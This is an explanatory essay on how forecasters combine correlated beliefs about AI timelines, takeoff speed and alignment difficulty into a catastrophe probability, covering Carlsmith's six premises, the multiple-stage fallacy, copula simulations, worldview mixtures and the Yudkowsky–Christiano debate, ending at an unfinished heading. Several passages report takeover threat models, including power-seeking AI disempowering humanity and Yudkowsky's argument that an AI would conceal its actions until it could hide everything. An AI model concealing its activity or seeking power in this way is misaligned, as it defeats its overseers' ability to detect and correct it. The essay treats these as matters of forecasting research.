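# Modeling beliefs about AI risk as mixtures of worldviews

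## What is being modeled: linked beliefs about AI risk

Forecasts of the risk from advanced AI usually combine answers to several narrower questions: when very capable AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, and how hard it will be to make it do what its developers intend. People's answers to these questions tend to be correlated. Someone who expects such AI within a few years often also expects rapid improvement afterwards and serious trouble controlling it, and someone who doubts one of these claims often doubts the others. Turning these answers into a single probability of catastrophe requires deciding how to represent the correlation, and that choice can change the result by a factor of two or more.

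Timelines are beliefs about when AI will reach a stated, very high level of capability, and the dates vary widely with the level stated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses a less demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the median in early 2026 was about 2033. Some forecasters expect major milestones much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that if progress continued at 75% of the pace in its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than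 its human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A forecast can cover timelines without covering takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, stops at the point where AI outdoes human AI researchers. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra measures takeoff by the progress of physical technology once AI can do all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI improves itself far beyond human level within months, then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback loop also needs automated factories and hardware, so the change is more gradual but still takes only years. Cotra suspects that many people who doubt the catastrophic risk expect no takeoff at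 all.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make highly capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Some writers define alignment more broadly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines it in terms of human values and interests, so an AI faithfully serving a malicious developer would not count as aligned. A person's risk estimate, often called P(doom), is their stated probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.

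### Why the answers go together

One premise can settle several questions about AI risk. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which today's language models lack, and cites the human cortex as proof that it exists. Once an AI built on that core does anything impressive, Byrnes expects superintelligence (AI much better than people at essentially everything) to need perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Byrnes expects the whole transition, from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence, to take two years at most. Byrnes also expects alignment to be harder, because this kind of AI would be more prone to scheming than language models and developers would have little time to study it before it became dangerous. Someone who rejects the premise loses this argument for both a fast transition and harder alignment. Byrnes does not expect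 AGI very soon, putting it "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

Causes in the world can also link the quantities, whatever anyone believes about them. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, starts from an estimate of the computation needed to train AGI. If the requirement is low, developers reach AGI sooner and also get from partly useful AI to AGI more quickly. Davidson's median requirement is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. With a median of about 10^31, Davidson would put about 40% on a takeoff of less than one year and about 70% on one of less than three.

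Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, found a similar link in their simulations. They looked at whether better research judgment, with no extra hardware, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the last. The speed-up was at least as steep as in their older, more aggressive model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs where AI surpassed the best human programmers in 2027. Part of the link arises because some parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. The rest comes from a correlation the modelers assumed between progress in coding and progress in research judgment.

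Even people who build such models disagree about whether short timelines go with fast takeoff. Kokotajlo suspects that the link might run the other way, because if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing hardware will have piled up and takeoff could be extremely fast. According to *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger 2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also seems to regard short timelines and fast takeoff as anti-correlated. Commenters on the essay on the forum LessWrong explain that in a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems speed up research on their successors and so bring AGI forward. One commenter accepts this mechanism but thinks that the difficulty of building AGI, which both delays AGI and slows takeoff, matters more.

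Both quantities also affect the chance that alignment fails, mostly by changing how much time there is to prepare. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the research organization Forethought considers a case in which AI fully automates AI research only by the end of 2045. Takeoff would then probably be slower than under shorter timelines, and today's safety researchers would have had 20 more years to work on the problem.

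Other explanations concern the people rather than the technology. Many people have no timelines of their own and borrow someone else's. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that they name that person, and its author suspects that the same problem affects discussions of P(doom). Temperament may matter as well. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) attributes the disagreement more to heuristics, metaphors and "folk theories" than to technical knowledge. It cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said his own worry came from being "mildly depressed". Heninger guesses that some people first settle on an overall level of gloom, a "general factor of doom", and then base their answers to specific questions on it.

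The explanations have different consequences for a model. If a low training requirement brings AGI forward and also speeds up takeoff, a forecaster who treats arrival date and takeoff speed as independent will get the wrong answer. Mood and deference link only people's reported beliefs. Suppose ten people report short timelines and hard alignment because they all read the same essay. Their agreement gives no reason to expect AI that arrives early to be hard to align.

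The beliefs within a worldview are only loosely linked. Cotra thinks that many people who are not especially worried now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. This is partly a matter of definition, because people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a weaker system, which is further from superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics" who may accept short timelines for the technology but still expect regulation, slow-moving organizations and shortages of robots to delay its effects to the 2040s or later. They treat this expected delay as a separate dimension of disagreement.

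### A three-step example

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of answers, such as "AGI by 2050 and a fast takeoff", while separate distributions cover each answer on its own. Two quantities are correlated if a high value of one makes a high value of the other more likely or, for a negative correlation, less likely. A worldview is a coherent set of beliefs that one can state without referring to a rival set. A mixture combines several complete distributions, one for each hypothesis or worldview, and weights each by the probability the forecaster gives to that hypothesis or worldview. The AI Futures Project makes its timelines forecast this way. It runs three forecasting methods separately, and each forecaster assigns weights to the three results.

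In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe requires three things in sequence: transformative AI by 2050 (AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution), a takeoff too fast for people to correct their mistakes, and a failure of alignment. A forecaster gives a weight of 0.2 to a pessimistic worldview, which implies a high risk of catastrophe, and 0.8 to an optimistic one, which implies a low risk.

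| Step | Pessimistic (weight 0.2) | Optimistic (weight 0.8) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Takeoff too fast to correct mistakes, if such AI arrives | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Alignment fails, if both of these happen | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Product of the three | 50.4% | 1% | 4.1% |

Multiplying the three numbers within each worldview gives a risk of 50.4% under the pessimistic one and 1% under the optimistic one. The mixture's risk is the weighted average of these two results, 0.2 × 50.4% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.9%. (This is the ordinary mean, and other ways of averaging give lower figures.) A forecaster could instead use the same inputs and weights but average each step across the worldviews first, then multiply the averages as if the steps were independent. With the averages in the last column, this gives 0.58 × 0.32 × 0.22 = 4.1%.

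The two calculations differ in how often the forecaster, in effect, picks a worldview. In the mixture, the forecaster picks once and keeps that worldview for all three steps. Multiplying the averages amounts to picking again at every step, which puts 48% of the weight on hybrids, such as pessimism about timelines combined with optimism about takeoff and alignment. The weight on pessimism at all three steps falls from 20% to 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Its contribution falls from 10.1 of the mixture's 10.9 percentage points to 0.4 points, and the hybrids make up a little of that loss.

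Another way to calculate the probability is to update the weights after each step. Transformative AI by 2050 is more probable under the pessimistic worldview, so its arrival should raise that worldview's weight from 20% to 31%, which raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 32% to 39%. If a fast takeoff follows, the weight should rise to 64%, which raises the chance that alignment fails from the table's 22% to 49%. Multiplying 0.58 by these two revised chances gives 10.9% again. The averages in the table were correct before anything had happened, but it was a mistake to keep using them after the earlier steps had come true.

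The gap depends on the worldviews differing in the same direction at several steps. If they differed at only one, both methods would agree. If the link between timelines and takeoff ran the other way, as Kokotajlo suspects it might, multiplying the averages could overstate the risk. Swapping the two takeoff figures, so that the pessimistic worldview has 0.2 and the optimistic one 0.8, gives 5.7% for the mixture and 8.7% for the product of the averages. A model with three separate quantities and suitable correlations between them could also produce the 10.9% figure, so the example does not show that a forecaster needs worldviews.

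### Three things that can have two peaks

People discussing AI risk often describe a distribution as bimodal, meaning it has two separate peaks, and they apply the word to three different things.

A mixture can describe estimates across people. Field cites one prominent researcher who puts the risk at 99% and another who puts it at effectively zero. But a wide spread can still have a single peak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which is consistent with one cluster of low estimates and a long tail of high ones. Heninger mentions a graph of estimates that looks "surprisingly bimodal", but the graph comes with a warning that it is full of errors.

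The word can also describe one person's uncertainty about the right estimate. The forecaster in the example gives a 20% chance that the true figure is about 50% and an 80% chance that it is about 1%. The average of 10.9% falls between the two peaks, where neither worldview puts the risk.

Finally, the distribution of outcomes can itself have two peaks. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes a common story in which humanity either solves alignment and reaches near-utopia or fails and dies out, so the future achieves close to 100% or close to 0% of its potential value. The essay rejects this view, arguing that progress will probably be more gradual, alignment may be fairly easy, and the future will likely remain a compromise among many parties.

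None of the three implies the others. If everyone in a population shared the forecaster's uncertainty, each person would report 10.9%, and a graph of their estimates would have a single peak. If instead a fifth of the people were certain of 50.4% and the rest were certain of 1%, the graph would have two peaks even though nobody was unsure of the right estimate. A person who is certain that the risk is exactly 10.9% can still expect the future to be either wonderful or terrible. A survey that finds two camps therefore does not show that each individual ought to reason with two worldviews.

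There are four main views on how to represent linked beliefs like these. The correlated-parameter view treats timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty as separate quantities, each with its own distribution, and adds correlations between them. The mixture view starts from a few coherent worldviews, works out a complete forecast under each, and weights the results. On the continuous view, opinions and hypotheses vary along a scale, and the modeler imposes the dividing lines between camps. On the policy view, the modeler keeps the probabilities of rival worldviews separate, works out what people should do under each worldview, and combines the recommendations.

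## First view: keep separate parameters and correlate them

The correlated-parameter view is attractive mainly because people can reject one input and keep the rest. Some people, for example, find the median training requirement of 10^36 operations in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) too high. When Davidson reran the simulation with a median of about 10^31, the median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to about 2034. The median takeoff, which starts when AI could automate 20% of those tasks, shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

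Each input also has its own evidence. Davidson estimates the pace of hardware progress from past research spending, and bases part of the estimate of takeoff on how intelligence varies with brain size. A critic can dispute the brain-size argument without taking a view on hardware. To find out which arguments matter most, Davidson moved each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks.

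Separate inputs can also show where a correlation comes from. In Davidson's model, a lower training requirement makes AGI arrive earlier and takeoff faster. With the requirement held fixed, a narrower gap between weaker AI and AGI also makes takeoff faster, but AGI arrives later because the weaker AI that would have sped up research arrives later too. Kokotajlo and Christiano doubt that short timelines go with fast takeoff. In a model like Davidson's, whether they do depends on which input the forecaster is most unsure about, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume an answer at the start.

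### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for catastrophe itself is by Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith splits the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who is much more pessimistic, gave rival figures in a review, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

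| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
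| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith calls the 5% "highly-unstable". Using low and high estimates for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations came to mind. The 5% is also a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. A note added in May 2022 raises the overall estimate to more than 10%.

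The breakdown in the table shows where Carlsmith and Soares disagree most. Soares's product is about 13 times Carlsmith's. The premises about the difficulty of alignment and about damage growing into a total loss of human power account for a factor of 5.3, and the other four together for a factor of 2.5. The two can therefore skip most of the argument about incentives and discuss, say, whether an AI disaster costing a trillion dollars would make governments act. Carlsmith expects such warnings and some response to them. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be capable of so much damage yet incapable of killing everyone, and cites the response to the coronavirus as evidence that governments would waste the warning anyway. The comparison is imperfect because Soares answered with a somewhat different class of AI systems in mind.

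Soares's figure is higher on all six premises. If a single underlying belief raises all of them, someone unsure about that belief should not treat the six as separate questions.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, argues that this style of estimate tends to make anything look improbable. The main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable but objects to the reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply stages often estimate each stage's probability without assuming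 that the earlier ones succeeded, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities like 90% for fear of sounding overconfident.

Soares applies this to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, so the overall probability of an argument with *n* steps drifts toward 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares also explains why the later probabilities should be high. If the first few steps come true, whatever process picked them out was probably reliable, and a common cause may be making all the steps more likely.

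The reply is that multiplication allows for common causes, as long as the probabilities are conditional. The rule

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

is exact however strongly the three events are correlated. In the three-step example above, the right conditional figures (58%, 39% and 49%) gave the same 10.9% as the mixture. Carlsmith's probabilities were conditional from the start, so the mistake of ignoring earlier steps does not apply to them in its simple form.

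The remaining doubt is whether people can use the method well. Yudkowsky thinks that imagining four successes changes someone's mind much less than seeing them happen would. His other example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate, in about 30 steps, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later) will work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worked out that Kaufman gave the freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, it would probably be for a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful business, that would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. Few people could trace such effects through 30 probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agrees that the method can be misused, but other commenters complained that Yudkowsky had not shown which of Kaufman's figures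 were wrong. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

Carlsmith had already listed this difficulty as a caveat and conceded part of the point in replies to Soares. Worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may overlap more with worlds in which humanity loses power entirely, so Carlsmith was considering a change to the fifth premise. Raising its probability from 40% to 60%, for instance, would raise the total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

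Carlsmith also argues that some claims need many things to go right. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of the steps. If a common cause links the steps, Carlsmith recommends making that cause a premise, and suggests candidates such as a fast takeoff, general incompetence in society, and "Eliezer [Yudkowsky] is right about stuff." Carlsmith sees little connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is and when AGI arrives or how well society responds. Our estimates of these would be linked mostly through learning whose judgment to trust.

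Rewording the argument has not settled the matter. Carlsmith's three-premise version also gives about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), but its figures were deliberately kept consistent with the longer version. Soares suggests also listing the conditions for survival. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, then modest-looking probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. The bias can also run the other way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies the same criticism to arguments that add up many separate ways for something to happen.

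The number of steps explains only a small part of the disagreement. Soares's estimate rose 8 percentage points, from 69% with six premises to 77% with three, while Soares and Carlsmith differ by 64 points on the six-premise version. Poor conditioning could still matter a good deal for someone whose probabilities are all in the middle range, as most of Carlsmith's are.

### How a simulation adds correlations

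Many inputs to a forecast are ranges rather than yes-or-no premises. A Monte Carlo simulation draws one value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution of results. If it draws each input independently, a draw with early AGI is no more likely than one with late AGI to have high alignment difficulty. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2024) warns that in cost estimates, the error from getting correlations wrong generally grows with distance from the median. With AI risk, people often worry most about the extreme combinations.

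Modelers often describe the link between two inputs with a rank correlation. They replace each input's values with their ranks, so that 24, 13 and 109 become 2, 1 and 3, and then calculate the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result runs from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the shape of either input's distribution.

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint distribution while leaving each of them unchanged. Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe how to do this with the copula that underlies the multivariate normal distribution, usually called the Gaussian copula. It needs only the separate distributions and a rank correlation for each pair. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2030 and a 22% chance that takeoff lasts less than 1.3 years, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between arrival date and length of takeoff. The simulation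 then works as follows:

1. Convert the rank correlation *r* into a correlation for normally distributed variables, using ρ = 2 sin(π*r*/6). Here 0.58 becomes 0.6.
2. Draw two independent standard normal numbers, *z* and *e*, and calculate a third, 0.6*z* + 0.8*e*, which has a correlation of 0.6 with *z*. If *z* is −1.28 and *e* is 0, the third number is −0.77.
3. Convert *z* and the third number into percentiles. The value −1.28 is at the 10th percentile of a normal distribution and −0.77 is at the 22nd.
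4. Look up those percentiles in the forecaster's own distributions, which gives AGI in 2030 and a takeoff of 1.3 years.
5. Run the model with these two values, record the result, and start again.

The early date pulled takeoff toward the fast end, but a different *e* would have produced a slower one.

The same method works for yes-or-no steps if the simulation counts a step as happening whenever its percentile falls below its probability. With the average probabilities from the three-step example and no correlation, all three steps happen 4.1% of the time, as before. A correlation of about 0.45 between each pair of normal variables gives roughly 10.9%, the same as the mixture of two worldviews. With perfect correlation the figure is 22%, the probability of the least likely step. A forecaster can therefore keep separate parameters without accepting the 4.1% figure, but the result depends heavily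 on a correlation that is hard to measure.

Davidson's simulation drew 10,000 sets of inputs and assumed that some inputs are correlated. The strongest correlation is between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, such as spending on software research and on hardware research. Davidson also assumes a medium correlation between the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, and another linking a low training requirement to faster growth in investment. The simulation redraws every input except the training requirement whenever the inputs imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. This also links inputs, because it rules out combining a low training requirement with a very wide gap. Davidson thinks the assumed correlations are probably too strong and make extreme results too common.

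The research group Epoch AI programmed the simulation. According to the instructions for its code, *Full Takeoff Model*, users can change the rank correlations between "buckets" of parameters in a spreadsheet. The instructions do not specify which copula, if any, the program uses.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also runs Monte Carlo simulations with different parameter settings. It links timelines and takeoff partly through the assumed correlation described earlier and partly by using the same formulas before and after AI takes over coding.

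### Argument maps

Some projects publish only the structure of the argument and let users supply the probabilities. MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on one another, then built a software version of the map that accepts probability estimates.

A more recent map comes from a project at AI Safety Camp, a research program. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026) starts from the range of opinion on the chance of extinction, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts above 99.99%. The map is a tree of ways AI could cause disaster. Users enter a probability for each, see how much changing an assumption changes their total, and compare their answers with other people's to find where they disagree. The project's members wanted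 a structure that people on every side could accept, a requirement they call "worldview independence", and concluded that every part of the map had to be a mathematical statement.

Under the correlated-parameter view, such a map is useful for finding disagreements, but its totals are only as good as the conditional probabilities that users enter. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about governments, for example, may need to revise several branches, and will get an inconsistent answer if they change only one. A map can avoid this by including the shared cause as a separate variable, but its designers then have to agree on what the shared causes are.

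### Where a single correlation falls short

A rank correlation summarizes a relationship in one number. *Copulas*, a guide from the risk-analysis software maker Vose Software, calls it a meaningful measure but "very limited in the patterns it can produce". Suppose that takeoff would be fast if AGI came very early, because it had turned out to be easy to build, or very late, because huge amounts of hardware had piled up, but slow if AGI came in between. The two effects could cancel and leave a rank correlation of zero. A Gaussian copula would then treat timelines and takeoff as independent, even though knowing one would help much in predicting the other.

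Copulas with the same rank correlation can also behave differently at the extremes. With the Gaussian copula and the correlation of 0.6 used above, if AGI arrives on one of the earliest 10% of dates, there is a 39% chance that takeoff is among the fastest 10%. For the earliest 1% of dates and the fastest 1% of takeoffs, the chance is only 19%. That is far more than the 1% expected without a correlation, but it keeps falling toward zero as the cutoff becomes more extreme. Someone who believes that extremely early AGI would almost guarantee an extremely fast takeoff can't express that with a Gaussian copula without also raising the correlation for ordinary dates. Other copulas keep a link at the extremes, but the forecaster then has to judge its strength with almost no data.

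The number of correlations grows quickly too. Three inputs have three pairs, 10 have 45 and 20 have 190. This is far fewer numbers than specifying every combination would take (10 yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers), but few people have a considered opinion about 45 correlations. The correlations must also be consistent with one another, and a forecaster who fills them in one by one can easily choose values that aren't. For example, if timelines and takeoff have a correlation of 0.8 in the normal variables, and so do takeoff and alignment difficulty, the correlation between timelines and alignment difficulty cannot be lower than 0.28.

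Carlsmith's advice to make the common cause a premise avoids many of these judgments. The forecaster adds one parameter for the common cause and estimates the others given each of its values, instead of guessing dozens of correlations. If that parameter is a yes-or-no question, such as whether intelligence has the simple core that Byrnes describes, the result is already a mixture of two complete forecasts, one for "yes" and one for "no", each with its own weight.

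## Second view: mix a few coherent worldviews

On the mixture view, a forecaster starts with a few complete accounts of how AI will develop instead of a list of separate quantities. The best argument for this is that people who disagree about AI often interpret the same evidence differently. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the speed of adoption as an example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. People who think AI is spreading at record speed point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. They add that both sides seem to grow more certain as evidence accumulates. A single distribution for the speed of adoption that peaked halfway between the two readings would not represent either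 side's view.

A second argument is that some combinations of input values make little sense. Suppose a simulation draws a case in which AI improves itself from human level to superintelligence within months, then takes 40 years to change the economy because companies are slow to adopt it. People who expect the first part usually think superintelligence could get around slow companies, while people who expect the second usually think such obstacles would prevent that kind of superintelligence. A model with independent inputs will regularly produce cases like this, which combine a conclusion from each group without the reasons behind either.

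Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a mutually reinforcing bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence. They warn that mixing pieces of rival worldviews can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". Because the parts of a worldview reinforce one another, they also accept that it is "more likely that we will be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". This is a reason to give their forecast a single weight instead of adjusting its parts one at a time.

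### The latent class model

Statisticians call this kind of mixture a latent class model. A latent class is an unobserved group that explains why certain answers go together, and here each class is a worldview. The formula is

p(x) = Σ *w*ₖ pₖ(x)

where *x* is a full set of values (an arrival date, a length of takeoff and a level of alignment difficulty, say), pₖ(x) is the probability of that set under worldview *k*, and *w*ₖ is the worldview's weight. The weights add up to 1. In the basic version, the quantities are independent within each worldview, so pₖ(x) is the product of one probability for each quantity.

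So a forecaster who knew which worldview was right would learn nothing more about takeoff from AGI arriving early. All of the correlation comes from not knowing which worldview is right. The model also needs few numbers. For 10 yes-or-no questions and two worldviews, it needs 20 probabilities and one weight, while the correlated-parameter model needs 10 probabilities and 45 correlations.

The size of the correlation follows from the weights and the gaps between the worldviews. Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Suppose the pessimistic worldview has weight *w* and gives quantities *A* and *B* means of *a*₁ and *b*₁, while the optimistic worldview gives them means of *a*₂ and *b*₂. The overall mean of *A* is *wa*₁ + (1 − *w*)*a*₂. The pessimistic mean differs from this by (1 − *w*)(*a*₁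 − *a*₂) and the optimistic mean by −*w*(*a*₁ − *a*₂), and the same goes for *B*. Since *A* and *B* are independent within each worldview, the average product of their deviations there is just the product of these differences. Weighting the two products gives

covariance = *w*(1 − *w*)²(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂) + (1 − *w*)*w*²(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

= *w*(1 − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

In the three-step example, the pessimistic worldview has a weight of 0.2, and the gaps are 0.4 for transformative AI by 2050 and 0.6 for a fast takeoff. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.0384. Multiplying the average probabilities of the two steps gives 18.6%. Adding the covariance gives 22.4%, the mixture's probability that both happen.

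If the worldviews agree about either quantity, one gap is zero, so the covariance is zero. If the pessimistic worldview has earlier AGI but a slower takeoff, the covariance between early arrival and fast takeoff is negative. For given gaps, the covariance is furthest from zero when the weights are equal, since *w*(1 − *w*) is then 0.25, compared with about 0.01 when one worldview has a weight of 1%. With equal weights and normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart on both quantities, the correlation is 0.5, and it rises to 0.69 when the means are three standard deviations apart.

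Independence within a worldview is a strong assumption. Someone can be confident in one worldview and still be unsure of Davidson's training requirement, which affects both timelines and takeoff. A modeler can allow for this by using a correlated-parameter model inside each worldview. The total covariance is then the average covariance within the worldviews plus the covariance of the worldviews' means.

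The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose that within each worldview, earlier AGI goes with slower takeoff because less hardware has piled up, so that earliness and speed have a correlation of −0.3. If the worldviews have equal weights and the pessimistic one averages two within-worldview standard deviations higher on both earliness and speed, the overall correlation is +0.35. Kokotajlo could be right that a late arrival makes takeoff faster, even if people who expect an early arrival also tend to expect a fast takeoff.

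### When a mixture has two peaks

Mixing two worldviews doesn't always produce two peaks. If two equally weighted normal distributions have the same standard deviation, their mixture has two peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The mixture is symmetrical, so it is flat at the midpoint between the means. A normal curve bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward farther out. When the means are more than two standard deviations apart, both curves bend upward at the midpoint, making it a dip between two peaks. When the means are closer, both curves bend downward there, and the midpoint is the top of a single peak.

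Even then, the dip between the peaks can be shallow. When the means are three standard deviations apart, the curve at the midpoint is still 64% as high as at the peaks. Unequal weights make a second peak harder to produce, because the tail of the larger distribution can hide the smaller one. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the means have to be almost three standard deviations apart for two peaks to appear.

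A forecaster could therefore be undecided between two worldviews and still have single-peaked distributions for timelines, takeoff and alignment difficulty. The risk estimate is more likely to have two peaks because it multiplies several quantities. In the three-step example, the pessimistic probabilities are 1.8, 4 and 7 times the optimistic ones, and the resulting risks differ by a factor of 50.

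Uncertainty within each worldview doesn't hide this difference, because the difference grows faster than the uncertainty on a log scale. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if the worldviews differ by the same amount *g* on the logarithm of each of *n* quantities, the logarithms of the products differ by *ng*. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation within each worldview grows only by a factor of √*n*. The gap measured in standard deviations therefore also grows by a factor of √*n*. A gap of 1.5 standard deviations on each input is too small to produce two peaks, but with three inputs the gap for the product is 2.6, which is enough if the weights are equal.

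This result may not hold if the worldviews differ in opposite directions on some inputs, because those gaps cancel, or if the errors within a worldview are strongly correlated, because the standard deviation then grows almost as fast as the gap. The calculation uses the logarithm of the risk, and a graph of the risk itself can have a different number of peaks.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on takeoff

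In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated AI takeoff in a series of written conversations. Both expected AI to transform the world and worried about alignment, but they started from different premises about intelligence and technology.

Yudkowsky's premise is that some designs for intelligence work across a very wide range of tasks, and that a small addition to a lesser design can be enough to produce one. The main evidence is human evolution. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain, but they have nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Human brains evolved to chip hand axes and outwit rivals, but they can also build nuclear power plants.

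A sudden takeoff follows from this premise. AI just short of the threshold might barely change the economy, especially because regulations would keep it out of work such as building houses. AI just past the threshold could improve itself rapidly. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently when each neutron sets off 1.001 others on average instead of 0.999. He therefore expects world output to stay on its usual trend until everyone suddenly dies.

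The premise also makes alignment harder. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so developers may never get a small disaster to learn from. Yudkowsky said that AGI would be no more worrying than coal, nuclear weapons or biological engineering if it were just like them.

Christiano assumes that important technologies attract investment and then improve fairly steadily. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so the jump from chimpanzees to humans reveals little about what happens when engineers try to make AI useful at every stage. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world overnight, someone should be able to build and profit from a slightly worse one. Christiano therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

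Christiano, though, thinks the basic problem of alignment is almost unrelated to takeoff speed. He argues that creating competitors with different goals is an easy way to lose control of the future, whether they arrive gradually or suddenly, and that a fast takeoff mainly makes it more useful to prepare in advance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from AI progress in the board game Go, as they did from evolution. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's program AlphaZero was about 10 years ahead of the earlier trend, but thought such jumps happen mostly in areas where few people have invested before. Yudkowsky saw AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, as an example of a new combination of ideas breaking a trend.

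A single parameter for the length of takeoff would miss much of this disagreement. Cotra, who took part in the conversations, noted that Yudkowsky thought the final stage could last from two hours to two years, while Christiano's estimate was about two years. They disagreed more about what weaker AI would do beforehand. The choice of measure also favored one side. Christiano described fast takeoff as annual growth jumping from 3% to 3,000%, and Yudkowsky objected that there would be no such period of growth. They also struggled to find a prediction to bet on.

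### Self-improvement or slow adoption

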